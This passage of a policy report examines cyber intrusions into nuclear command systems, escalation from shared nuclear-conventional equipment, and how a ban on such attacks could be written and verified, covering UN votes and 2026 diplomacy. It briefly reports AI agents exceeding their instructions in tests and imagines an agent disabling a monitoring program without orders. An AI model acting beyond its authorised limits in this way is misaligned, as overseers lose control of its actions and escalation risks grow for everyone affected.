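More powerful attacks need longer preparation inside the network, which the US military calls operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a US-Chinese crisis might escalate, cites the hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 after long reconnaissance. There is some evidence that they broke in to spy and only later decided to attack, in which case even a correct early judgment of their intentions would have become wrong.

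Investigators can look for clues to the purpose of hidden software, such as small tests or a sudden rise in traffic between the software and its controllers. They can also consider what the network is for, since the computers that run a power station hold few secrets worth stealing. But these clues are rarely conclusive. Even if investigators prove that the software can only copy data, its owner could use the same security flaw to bring in something destructive, as Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. Investigators can't rule this out until they find and fix the flaw.

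The intruder can do little to reassure the victim. If it admitted which networks it had entered, the victim could shut it out. The victim would also find it hard to believe a promise only to spy, because the intruder could use the same access to attack an hour later.

Proof that an intruder was only spying would not always reassure the victim either. An intruder who copies the locations of mobile missiles has damaged nothing, but an enemy could use those locations to destroy the missiles. Acton compares this with satellite spying, where a country usually can't tell whether its camouflage has worked. If it catches an intruder in its command network, it knows that some of its defences have failed.

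Ordinary spying can alarm senior officials. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks in an operation known as Moonlight Maze. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the intelligence committees of Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States responded by breaking into Russian computers to learn more. In a faster crisis, the president might hear about an intrusion without the specialists who see them every week in the room.

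### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

Even an obvious attack may leave the victim unsure whether the attacker wanted to weaken its nuclear or its conventional forces, because the two share equipment. Acton (2018) writes in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* that they do so in the United States, Russia and China. All three countries also appear to put growing emphasis on attacking an enemy's command and sensor networks in a conventional war. Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on shared equipment that is meant to hamper conventional operations but also damages nuclear ones.

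The examples below come from that brief, from Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) and from Acton, Li and Zhao's *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018). Russia and China disclose less than the United States, so there is less evidence about their systems.

| Country | Shared equipment | Nuclear role | Conventional role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early-warning satellites | Detect nuclear missile launches | Alert defences against conventional missiles |
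| United States | Radar at Fylingdales, England | Tracks nuclear missiles | Helps defend against conventional missiles |
| United States | Communications satellites | Carry nuclear orders | Carry ordinary military messages |
| Russia | Ground-based warning radars | Warn of a nuclear attack | Track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites |
| China | Air-defence radars | Help protect nuclear forces | Help protect conventional forces |
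| China | Some missile bases | Oversee nuclear missile brigades | Oversee conventional missile brigades |

An enemy has more reason to attack some American radars than others. Russian experts in the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) say that the radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska all support both nuclear warning and missile defence. Acton thought in 2019 that only the British radar, at Fylingdales, was likely to help much in defending against conventional missiles, but that others could take on this role as the range of those missiles increased.

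New weapons can also give a conventional role to equipment that had served only nuclear forces. Acton expected this to happen to Russian and Chinese warning satellites if the United States deployed long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, because satellites would be the best way to detect the gliders' launch. The United States would then have a reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war, when it might otherwise have left them alone.

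The accidental spread of malware that Acton warns about could happen through aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, because the networks for nuclear and conventional operations may connect through these weapons. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has them. The risk could grow in the United States, where the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, according to Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

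Russia or China might respond to an incidental attack because they feared the United States was about to disarm them. American leaders are much less worried about being disarmed, so Acton describes two other ways an attack could lead them to escalate. They might take the loss of their warning satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike, which he calls misinterpreted warning. Or they might fear losing the sensors they need for damage limitation, and act while those sensors still work.

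### One night of a war, seen from both sides

The following scenario is invented, but its opening and most of the reactions in it come from Acton's work. Russia is fighting NATO in the Baltic with conventional weapons.

| What happens | What Russia knows | What the United States knows |
|---|---|---|
| Russia fires conventional missiles at air bases in Poland. American satellites detect the launches, and NATO shoots most of the missiles down. | It needs the satellites out of action for one night. | Its defences work, and Russia will want to stop them. |
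| Russian hackers disable the ground station that receives the satellites' data. | It is attacking conventional missile defence, and its nuclear forces have not moved. | It has lost part of its nuclear warning. The cause could be a fault, a conventional attack or preparation for a nuclear one. |
| American investigators find Russian software in a computer that handles radar data. | A different Russian agency put it there a year ago to watch for an American nuclear strike. | It could lose its second source of warning next. |
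| The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continue. It also bombs a radar deep inside Russia that helps guide anti-satellite weapons. | The United States has made a nuclear threat and destroyed a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. | It is trying to protect its remaining satellites. |
| Russia moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases. | It is making sure that it can retaliate. | Russian nuclear forces are moving, as they might before a strike. |

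The missiles flying toward Poland are a good reason to think that Russia disabled the ground station for conventional purposes. But the same satellites alert the defences that protect American cities, so blinding them would help a small nuclear strike get through. Radars would still detect the nuclear missiles, but later in flight, leaving the president less time to decide.

The old spying software probably does the most harm, because it casts doubt on the radars that officers would use to check whether an attack was real. The Russian hackers who disabled the ground station may not know that the spying software exists. Russia could explain that it only wanted to stop the interceptors, but it would have good reason to say the same if it were planning a nuclear strike.

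By the end of the night, each government has good evidence that the other is doing something dangerous, but neither knows why. American satellites and spies can see that Russian missiles have left their bases, and Russia really has lost a warning radar.

Acton thinks the United States would be more likely to turn first to threats, or to conventional strikes like the one on the radar, than to use nuclear weapons. But those responses would make the next misunderstanding more dangerous. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Acton and his co-authors think Moscow might begin preparing its intercontinental missiles so it could fire them at very short notice.

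Acton and colleagues also found that Russia and China do not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Leaders who think such escalation is unlikely take fewer precautions against it in peacetime, and in wartime they are quicker to assume that an ambiguous attack was deliberate.

### Finding the culprit

In wartime, a state naturally suspects its enemy. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered hackers had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The general in charge of information operations worried that losing one part of the supply system could hold up a deployment. Officials had already begun preparing a response when investigators traced the hacking to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

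Investigators usually become more accurate with time, but a crisis may move faster than they do. The United States also has several nuclear-armed rivals with a reason to break into its command system. In the Baltic war, the software in the radar computer could just as easily have been Chinese. China's spies might already have been in that network when the war began, even if China did not want a war between Russia and the United States.

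Strategists call a war catalytic if a third party sets it off between two others. During the Cold War, some Americans feared that China might fire a nuclear missile at one superpower so that it would blame the other. Acton calls this absurd, because China would have had nothing to gain from nuclear war. But he thinks hacking makes an unintended catalytic war plausible.

An attacker can also deliberately imitate another state. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers later concluded that the attackers had planted them, and the American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. Few governments would risk causing a nuclear war between their rivals, but one that wanted only to embarrass a rival, or to hide its own spying, might leave similar clues in a military network without realising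 how the victim would interpret them.

Doubt about who attacked can also discourage retaliation, since a government with several enemies may worry about hitting the wrong one. That restraint is less likely if it is already at war with the obvious suspect.

### What AI changes

AI could give investigators more intrusions to investigate at once. Suppose a government has ten teams and each needs two days to understand an intrusion. Ten intrusions would take them two days, but a hundred would take 20. A hundred is plausible, given how cheaply AI agents attacked networks in the British tests. Defenders can also use AI to sort through the intrusions, but officials would then have to trust its conclusions about whether war was coming.

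AI could also make recent intrusions more alarming. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* judged in 2020 that hackers who began preparing a complex attack after a crisis had started would almost certainly be too late. Officials who found an intrusion that began during a crisis could therefore reasonably hope it was harmless. Since then, AI agents have taken over a simulated company network in about 15 hours. A nuclear command network should be much harder to take over, but officials would find it more difficult to dismiss an intrusion just because it was recent.

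False data can also hide an attack, as when Stuxnet fed reassuring readings to Iranian operators. If leaders believe a rival could do the same to their warning sensors, they can no longer take a normal screen as proof that nothing is wrong. Acton argues that a state could then reasonably suspect an attack even without any sign of one. Operators might also be tempted to blame hackers for a fault that would otherwise be their own responsibility.

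China may find it harder than the United States to catch false data by comparing different kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks that safeguard. They report that Chinese experts hope AI will help separate real warnings from false ones. AI may not do this well, because nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train it on. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that software trained on simulated surprise attacks might learn misleading signs and mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

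The hardest new problem is that a government may truthfully deny ordering an attack by its own AI. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in tests, and a government whose agent did so inside a rival's network might not know at first. Suppose the rival calls to ask who disabled its warning computer. Officials check with their hacking units, learn that nobody gave such an order, and deny any involvement. Two hours later they find the agent's records and have to call back to correct themselves. The rival now has less reason to believe them, even though their first answer was honest.

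A government that did order an attack could also blame an AI agent. If victims accept that excuse, attackers can use it to avoid retaliation, but if victims reject it, they will treat real accidents as deliberate attacks. A hotline would deliver the explanation sooner but would not help prove it.

Some attacks also fall between an order and an accident, as in the earlier example of an AI system that picks a nuclear relay during an approved campaign. The Arms Control Association describes another case, in which AI planning software underestimates the risk of escalation because of poor training data. Officers might approve a strike it recommends without knowing that the target is a nuclear command facility.

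### Why past restraint may not last

Governments have usually responded to cyber operations with restraint. Schneider reviews research based on large sets of cyber incidents, hacking during conventional wars, war games and surveys. She reports that none of it links cyber operations to more violent crises, and some suggests they can make crises calmer. Americans in one survey were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same harm.

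States may hold back after a cyberattack for several reasons. Most cyberattacks do little lasting physical damage, and they seem to provoke less emotion than open violence. Leaders may also read a cyberattack as a sign that the other side wants to avoid a shooting war. When nobody is sure what an intruder intended, moderate officials can use that doubt to argue for waiting.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* makes a similar argument about entanglement. It points out that countries have attacked weapon systems that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war, and argues that a state attacked this way has better choices than nuclear war.

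This evidence makes immediate nuclear use look unlikely, but much of it comes from attacks that threatened far less than a country's ability to retaliate. If leaders have shown restraint because most cyberattacks do little damage, they have less reason to show it when an attack could blind their missile warning.

The past cases also gave people time to investigate. American officials could take as long as they needed over the 1998 hacking, because Iraq had no nuclear missiles that might arrive within half an hour. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that the United States and China had not faced a military crisis with each other since both began building cyber forces in the mid-2000s, and that such a crisis is hard to reproduce in surveys and simulations. The paper found that Chinese writers recognise how hard it is to tell preparation from attack, but it found no sign that China had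 carefully studied the danger of escalation.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that cyber operations had not been escalatory, but warned that the first Trump administration's move toward pre-emptive hacking might make them so. Rivals that had come to expect spying in their networks would then have more reason to fear an attack.

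## Whether a ban could be written and checked

Officials who find an intruder may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, or a nuclear target from a conventional one. Diplomats writing a ban would have to decide which of these differences matter, and then find a way to check whether the other side was complying.

### What the text would have to settle

A ban has to identify the systems it protects, but describing them precisely would help an enemy attack them. A list of the relay stations that carry launch orders, for example, would show a rival which sites to hack or bomb. A vague description would keep that information secret but leave a hacking unit unsure whether a given network is off limits.

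New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic arms) shows that rivals can exchange sensitive lists. The two countries kept a database on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and neither could publish coordinates or site diagrams unless the other agreed. This rule kept the details from the public and other countries, but the two rivals still shared them with each other. Russia revealed little by telling the United States where its silos were, because American satellites could already see them. By contrast, a country wants to keep the layout of its launch network secret from its rival above all.

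Drafters could combine the two approaches by listing sites everyone already knows about, such as large warning radars and the best-known command posts, and defining the rest by function. Iore would define his whole treaty by function. Unlisted systems would get weaker protection, since an attacker could plausibly say it didn't know what it had hit. The length of the list would also need a limit, or a state could declare all its air force networks nuclear and make ordinary attacks on them illegal.

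NTI's proposal would protect missiles and bombers, warhead production and known suppliers as well as command systems. But a company that makes parts for nuclear missiles may also make parts for fighter aircraft, and a spy who broke in to steal the aircraft designs would breach the ban without meaning to.

Satellites that carry both nuclear and conventional traffic are even harder to cover. If a ban protects them, a state can send its ordinary military traffic through them and gain a safe communications network for a conventional war. If it doesn't, an enemy can legally cut a link that carries nuclear orders. New START dealt with a similar problem by separating nuclear from non-nuclear heavy bombers. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, neither could base both kinds at the same airfield, and bombers of the same type had to be distinguishable by role. A ban could likewise protect only satellites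 that a state reserves for nuclear use, but the United States would then have to build some, because conventional forces use its protected communications satellites more than nuclear forces do.

A less restrictive compromise would forbid anyone to destroy or permanently disable a shared satellite but allow local jamming over a battlefield. Such jamming might cut off troops in Poland without affecting a submarine in the Pacific. The drafters would have to prohibit jamming near missile bases and command posts.

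They would also have to decide whether to ban spying. NTI would forbid digital spying inside nuclear command systems and argues that neither country would lose much, because the information would probably not be decisive. Levite and colleagues think early-warning intelligence is especially desirable. A ban on entering networks would still allow intelligence from other sources, including satellite photographs and intercepted radio signals. Iore's promise not to target key personnel in surveillance would go further and might make it illegal to track the aircraft carrying a president.

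A ban that permits spying can't do much to stop preparation for an attack. A violation could begin when an intruder enters a network, when the intruder leaves something harmful there, or when someone uses it. If only use counts, the victim can't complain until it has been attacked. A rule against planting harmful software would miss stolen passwords and access gained by spying, which can later serve an attack. Drafters who want to outlaw preparation therefore have to outlaw entry, and governments that value the intelligence will resist.

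The remaining choice is whether the ban applies in wartime. NTI's pledge would apply "in peacetime and during periods of increased tension", which leaves out war, when one side is most likely to attack shared equipment. A peacetime rule would not stop bombing, but it would still weaken wartime cyberattacks, because hackers need months or years inside a network to prepare them.

A ban meant to last through a war would also need a strict rule on withdrawal. Either party could leave New START on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Almost any war between nuclear powers would meet that test, and a government that was losing might not wait three months. Drafters could suspend the right to withdraw during a war, but leaders' compliance would still depend mostly on whether they feared retaliation.

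### Three sample rules

The following wording is invented, and a real text would need many more definitions.

1. Neither country will disrupt, damage or deceive systems that the other uses only for nuclear warning and command, by any means, in peace or war.
2. Neither country will enter, disrupt, damage or deceive any system that supports the other's nuclear warning or command, including shared systems, by any means, in peace or war.
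3. Neither country will let an AI system begin an attack on the other's nuclear command system unless a person has approved that target.

| Act | No attacks on purely nuclear systems | No entry or attack, shared systems included | No AI attack without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files from a warning network | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Leaving a hidden account there for later use | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
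| Jamming a satellite that carries nuclear and ordinary messages | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if a person orders it |
| Blocking launch orders on a president's instructions | Forbidden if the link is purely nuclear | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Bombing a radar used only for nuclear warning | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if a person orders it |
| A spying agent disables a monitoring program in a warning network without orders | Forbidden if the network is purely nuclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |

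Militaries could accept the rule on purely nuclear systems, but it would not address the danger in the hypothetical Baltic war. Russian hackers in that scenario disable a ground station that serves both missile defence and nuclear warning, which the rule would allow. The no-entry rule would cover the ground station, but Russian commanders would be strongly tempted to break it because the station would be helping NATO shoot down their missiles.

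All three rules should make a state responsible for what its agents do, whatever the state intended. The Future of Life Institute's main clause does not do this.

### What older agreements protected

The closest precedent in subject is the 1971 US-Soviet *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which grew out of the strategic arms talks and the fear that a malfunction, a misread incident or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war (U.S. Department of State, 1971). Each country promised to tell the other immediately about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and about signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

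The agreement required a country that suffered interference to report it, but did not forbid anyone to interfere. There was therefore nothing to inspect, and the two governments relied on consultation to settle questions. The agreement remains in force between Washington and Moscow, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It could be useful in an AI incident, because a government that hears of a failure can check whether its own hackers or agents were responsible before the victim reaches a conclusion. But China is not a party, and a state under attack may not want to reveal failing sensors to its main suspect.

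The arms treaties went further and protected some equipment. From 1972 on, American and Soviet or Russian negotiators repeatedly agreed not to interfere with "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors that each country uses to check the other's compliance. New START included the same promise and also banned concealment that would impede this monitoring, apart from normal cover at missile bases. The articles name no satellites, so the two rivals agreed to leave secret and valuable military equipment alone without describing it.

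This is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but the promise protected systems used to monitor the treaty, not those used to control nuclear weapons. A warning satellite might have qualified if it also observed missile tests, but a command bunker or a submarine's radio link would not have. Interference with a photographic satellite is also easier to notice than a hidden account on a computer, and it gives the other country an obvious reason to stop trusting the treaty's limits. The protection lapsed with New START in February 2026.

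India and Pakistan have the clearest ban on attacking listed sites. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each must not take any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations, such as reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists with the sites' coordinates. Neither can inspect the other's sites, but each would probably know if someone bombed one of its reactors.

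The agreement doesn't cover command centres, so India's strike in May 2025 on an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres would not have breached it even if a missile had hit one. The lists are also confidential, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether a strike broke the agreement. During the same fighting, rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, but the public could not tell whether the site was on Pakistan's list. Reactors also stay in one place, and a strike on one could spread radiation over both countries. That gives each country a reason for restraint that doesn't apply to a communications network.

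A 2015 precedent deals with hacking directly. Experts appointed by 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on a set of norms. One is that states should not breach their obligations under international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. A missile-warning centre doesn't obviously serve the public in this sense. The norms are not legally binding, and no UN body rules on whether a country has broken them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that events in Ukraine call into question Russia's commitment to the infrastructure norm.

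The other is a promise Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Ordinary spying remained allowed, so the same intrusion could be acceptable or forbidden depending on who later used the files. The two governments also set up regular ministerial talks and a way to ask each other for help with investigations.

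Outsiders could partly judge whether the promise worked, because private security companies protect thousands of businesses and see many of the attacks on them. In 2016 one of them, FireEye, reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. The promise may have reduced theft for a while, or changes inside China's military may have done so. No company has a comparable view of nuclear command networks, so a ban on attacking them would lack even this uncertain evidence.

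### Why inspectors can't count hidden access

American and Russian treaties used several checks that supported one another. Each country gathered most of the information with its own satellites and sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. From the 1980s, the treaties also required data exchanges, notices of changes, and inspections to confirm the declared data. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules, and inspectors could check the declared numbers at missile bases. A new silo came under the treaty when its door was first installed and closed.

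Satellites can't photograph hidden access to a nuclear command system. Missiles are large and slow to build, but people can copy or delete code in seconds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Methods for working out what happens inside AI models aren't yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

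Inspectors would also struggle to know where to look. The evidence of an intrusion is in the victim's network, which the victim can already search. To show that it had no access to Chinese launch systems, the United States would have to open the records of its hacking units, which would also reveal its access to other countries' networks. No intelligence agency is likely to agree to this, and one that did could still keep a copy of its tools on a laptop in another building.

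The Future of Life Institute expects checks on AI to be particularly difficult because inspectors can't see an algorithm as they can see a missile. Inspectors would learn little about compliance even from a full copy of the model, because the same model can find flaws for both defenders and attackers. The danger depends on the model's instructions and permissions, which an operator can change quickly.

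A human-only rule may be the hardest of the three sample rules to check, because an attack can look the same to the victim whether an officer or an agent chose the target. Logs could help if each government sent the other a daily digital fingerprint of its approval records, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. After an incident, a government could reveal the relevant entry and prove that it existed beforehand. That would expose a record invented afterwards, but it wouldn't prove that the log was complete or that the officer had understood what he was approving.

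Violations would also be hard to detect in time. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification is effective if a country can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit. If Russia had secretly built extra missiles, the United States would have had months or years to react. But if a state hid its access to an enemy's command system for two years and used it on the first night of a war, the enemy would have only a few minutes to react.

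Physical attacks are much easier to check. A country knows when someone has bombed its radar, and other countries' satellites can usually confirm the damage. Countries could therefore verify the general ban as it applies to bombs and missiles, but not to the hidden access that governments are most tempted to keep.

### Checks that don't need inspectors

With no inspectors, the victim's own defenders would have to find most violations. If they had an even chance of finding any one hidden intrusion within a year, and each had an independent chance of discovery, a rival that planted four would keep all of them secret for the year only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Defenders would probably detect a large programme of cheating but might miss a single careful intrusion. Governments would therefore have some reason to obey the ban, but little reason to rely on their rivals obeying it.

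Finding an intruder is only useful if the United States and Russia can talk about it. NTI wants them to use their cyber hotline within hours of a suspected incident involving nuclear systems, and to agree in advance what kind of technical detail each will share. Without that agreement, the victim might share too little for the other side to investigate, for fear of revealing how it found the intruder. NTI adds that the links between the two countries' risk-reduction centres could fail in a nuclear crisis, so leaders would need a separate secure connection.

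Less urgent disputes need a regular forum. New START created a commission where the United States and Russia could settle ambiguities in private, and either could raise new kinds of weapons the treaty hadn't foreseen. A ban on attacking command systems would need this flexibility even more, since AI and military networks change faster than missiles. NTI also proposes that militaries announce cyber exercises in advance, much as navies share information about their movements under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. In November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

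Each government's internal rules may prevent more violations than any measure the other side can check. One example is NTI's requirement that the leader who controls nuclear use approve the riskiest cyber operations. For AI agents, a military could add technical limits, such as blocking connections to known nuclear networks and stopping the agent when it meets a system it can't identify. Rivals could not see whether these limits were working, but the limits would still reduce the chance of an accident, which is the main purpose of the narrow ban.

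Penalties are the weakest part of the arrangement. To justify punishing a violator, a government has to persuade its allies that the violation happened, and the best evidence may reveal how it detected the intrusion. It could share that evidence privately with a few allies, then expel diplomats, impose sanctions, suspend exchanges of launch data or demand that the intruders leave its systems. Breaking into the violator's command system in return would be a poor penalty, because it would create the danger the ban was supposed to reduce. Most other penalties would have little effect in a war, since the two countries would probably have already cut off trade and expelled each other's diplomats.

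Such an agreement would be closer to the 2015 trade-secrets promise than to New START. NTI accepts this and suggests that either country could start by making a voluntary pledge on its own while researchers look for better ways to monitor compliance.

### When breaking the rule looks like war

If a ban largely worked, the few intrusions that still happened would be more frightening. In the earlier example, a discovery in a crisis raised a government's estimate of an attack from 20% to about 69%. Suppose a ban on entry cut the chance of finding a harmless intruder from 0.1 to 0.02, because most spies obeyed it, but left the chance of finding a real attacker at 0.9. The same discovery would then give:

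0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.02) = about 92%

The benefit is that harmless discoveries would be much less common. The next table shows both effects. In a "mistaken strike", the government strikes first when no attack was coming. The threshold is the estimate above which the government prefers to strike.

| | No ban | Ban on entry that most spies obey |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after a discovery in a quiet period (1% before) | About 8% | About 31% |
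| Estimate after a discovery in a crisis (20% before) | About 69% | About 92% |
| Crises with a harmless discovery | 8% | 1.6% |
| Crises with a mistaken strike, threshold 0.6 | 8% | 1.6% |
| Crises with a mistaken strike, threshold 0.8 | None | 1.6% |
| Crises with a mistaken strike, threshold 0.95 | None | None |

The ban removes four-fifths of the mistaken strikes by a nervous government with a threshold of 0.6 and makes no difference for a very patient one. It does harm for governments in between, which would take an intruder they would otherwise have dismissed as a sign of war. Finding no intruder in a crisis would be barely more reassuring than it was without the ban, since the estimate would then be about 2.5% instead of 2.7%.

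These results depend on the ban discouraging spies more than attackers. If it cut both kinds of intrusion by the same proportion, the estimate after a discovery would stay at 69%. An equal reduction seems unlikely, because a government can give up a little peacetime spying without losing much, but one that has decided to launch a disarming strike won't hold back because of a ban.

A ban might also make leaders less suspicious to begin with. The ban would have to lower the starting estimate in a crisis from 20% to about 5% to keep the estimate after a discovery at 69%. A starting estimate of 8% would be just low enough to keep a government with a threshold of 80% from striking. It would be optimistic to expect an unverifiable promise to have that much effect during a confrontation.

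The accused government's response to the discovery may matter more. Suppose that response is nine times as likely if the government is not planning an attack as if it is. The victim's estimate would then fall from 92% to about 56%, below all three thresholds in the table. A telephone denial wouldn't achieve this, because an attacker would deny it too. The response would have to make an attack harder, for example by sending bombers back to base in view of the victim's satellites, or by revealing and closing the government's other access to the victim's networks.

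The example counts only discovered intrusions, so it leaves out one advantage of a no-entry rule. Fewer intrusions would also mean less undetected access, the kind Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous. A government might reasonably accept that a discovered breach would be slightly more alarming in exchange for its rival having less hidden access.

A ban on attacks that tolerates spying would avoid most of the extra alarm but leave the hidden access in place. If two governments want to forbid entry as well, they should have the notice procedure working first, so that each knows whom to contact when the first violation occurs.

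## Whether the nuclear powers would agree

The promises the major nuclear powers have made so far about AI and nuclear weapons cover how they run their own forces, and none protects a rival's command system.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly quoted these words in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

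The statement covers only the decision to launch. AI could still produce the warning that led to the decision or carry the order afterwards. The statement also does not forbid either country to attack the other's command system. If an American AI agent cut China's launch communications, the United States would not have violated the statement, because a person in Beijing would still decide whether to launch.

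France, Britain and the United States have made a broader commitment. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN for all three, commits them to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That should include the most important parts of warning and communications. The statement also shows that the Trump administration kept the principle Biden had endorsed.

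China has been more cautious about broad wording. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries present pledged human control over all actions concerning nuclear use, but China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024). Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. This suggests that a short text between two leaders can succeed where a longer one at a large summit has failed.

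But both countries gave up very little by making the promise if, as Shanahan thought, neither meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. A ban on attacking command systems would take away an option that some military planners want.

### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2025, after consultations that began in July. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December. In its operative paragraphs, it:

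- demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI;
- urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this, and confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves;
- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
- puts the subject on its agenda for the next session.

The resolution isn't legally binding and doesn't forbid attacks on another state's command system. The closest passage is a preamble paragraph that lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the technical weaknesses of AI. It describes intrusion as a risk to a state that installs AI, but doesn't oblige other states to refrain from it. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph, partly because it seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, according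 to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

In its resolution, the Assembly asks states for policies on their own systems. A supporter of a ban could argue that disabling a rival's command system removes the human control that the Assembly demands, but this reading is strained.

The UN General Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised several of their reasons, and Russia gave its own in a speech recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

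| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text said too little about the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The initiative was premature, nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion, and nobody had agreed definitions of AI or human control |
| Israel | Against | Its speech before the vote dealt with other resolutions |
| North Korea | Against | None reported by RSIS |
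| China | Abstained | Similar to the other recognised nuclear powers, according to RSIS |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond command systems, and differences in how states run and disclose those systems |
| India | Abstained | Its speech before the vote dealt with other resolutions |

Russia's point about definitions has some merit, since Switzerland also thought that the text did not deal with what human control means for nuclear weapons. The complaint about benefits is weaker, since Australia shared it and still voted in favour. Mexico had already softened the draft to win support. Egypt regretted how much less ambitious the text had become, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

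Three of the nuclear powers reaffirmed human control when explaining why they had opposed the resolution, so these votes don't show opposition to human control itself. The nuclear powers seem more concerned about who sets the rules. The American delegation objected more bluntly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

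The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. Most of the nuclear-armed states that resisted the nuclear text were therefore willing to let the UN discuss military AI more generally.

A ban on attacks would raise different objections. Countries could still use AI in their own warning centres, so the complaint about lost benefits would mostly disappear. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether these governments would sign such a ban, but good evidence that they would not want the General Assembly to write it.

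### The diplomatic record of 2026

Larger negotiations went badly in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus. In October, a UN committee adopted a Japanese disarmament resolution that referred to this failure. China and Russia voted against it, while the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

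Talks on military AI did little better. The United States and China declined to join the declaration of the summit in A Coruña, Spain, the third in the series that had met in Seoul, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. At a conference in November, about 100 countries wanted to regulate weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the conference agreed only to further discussions within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

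The most useful development followed Trump and Xi's meeting in September. Axios and Reuters reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could carry the kind of message Jiang wanted for his hotline, but it does not commit either country to refrain from attacks.

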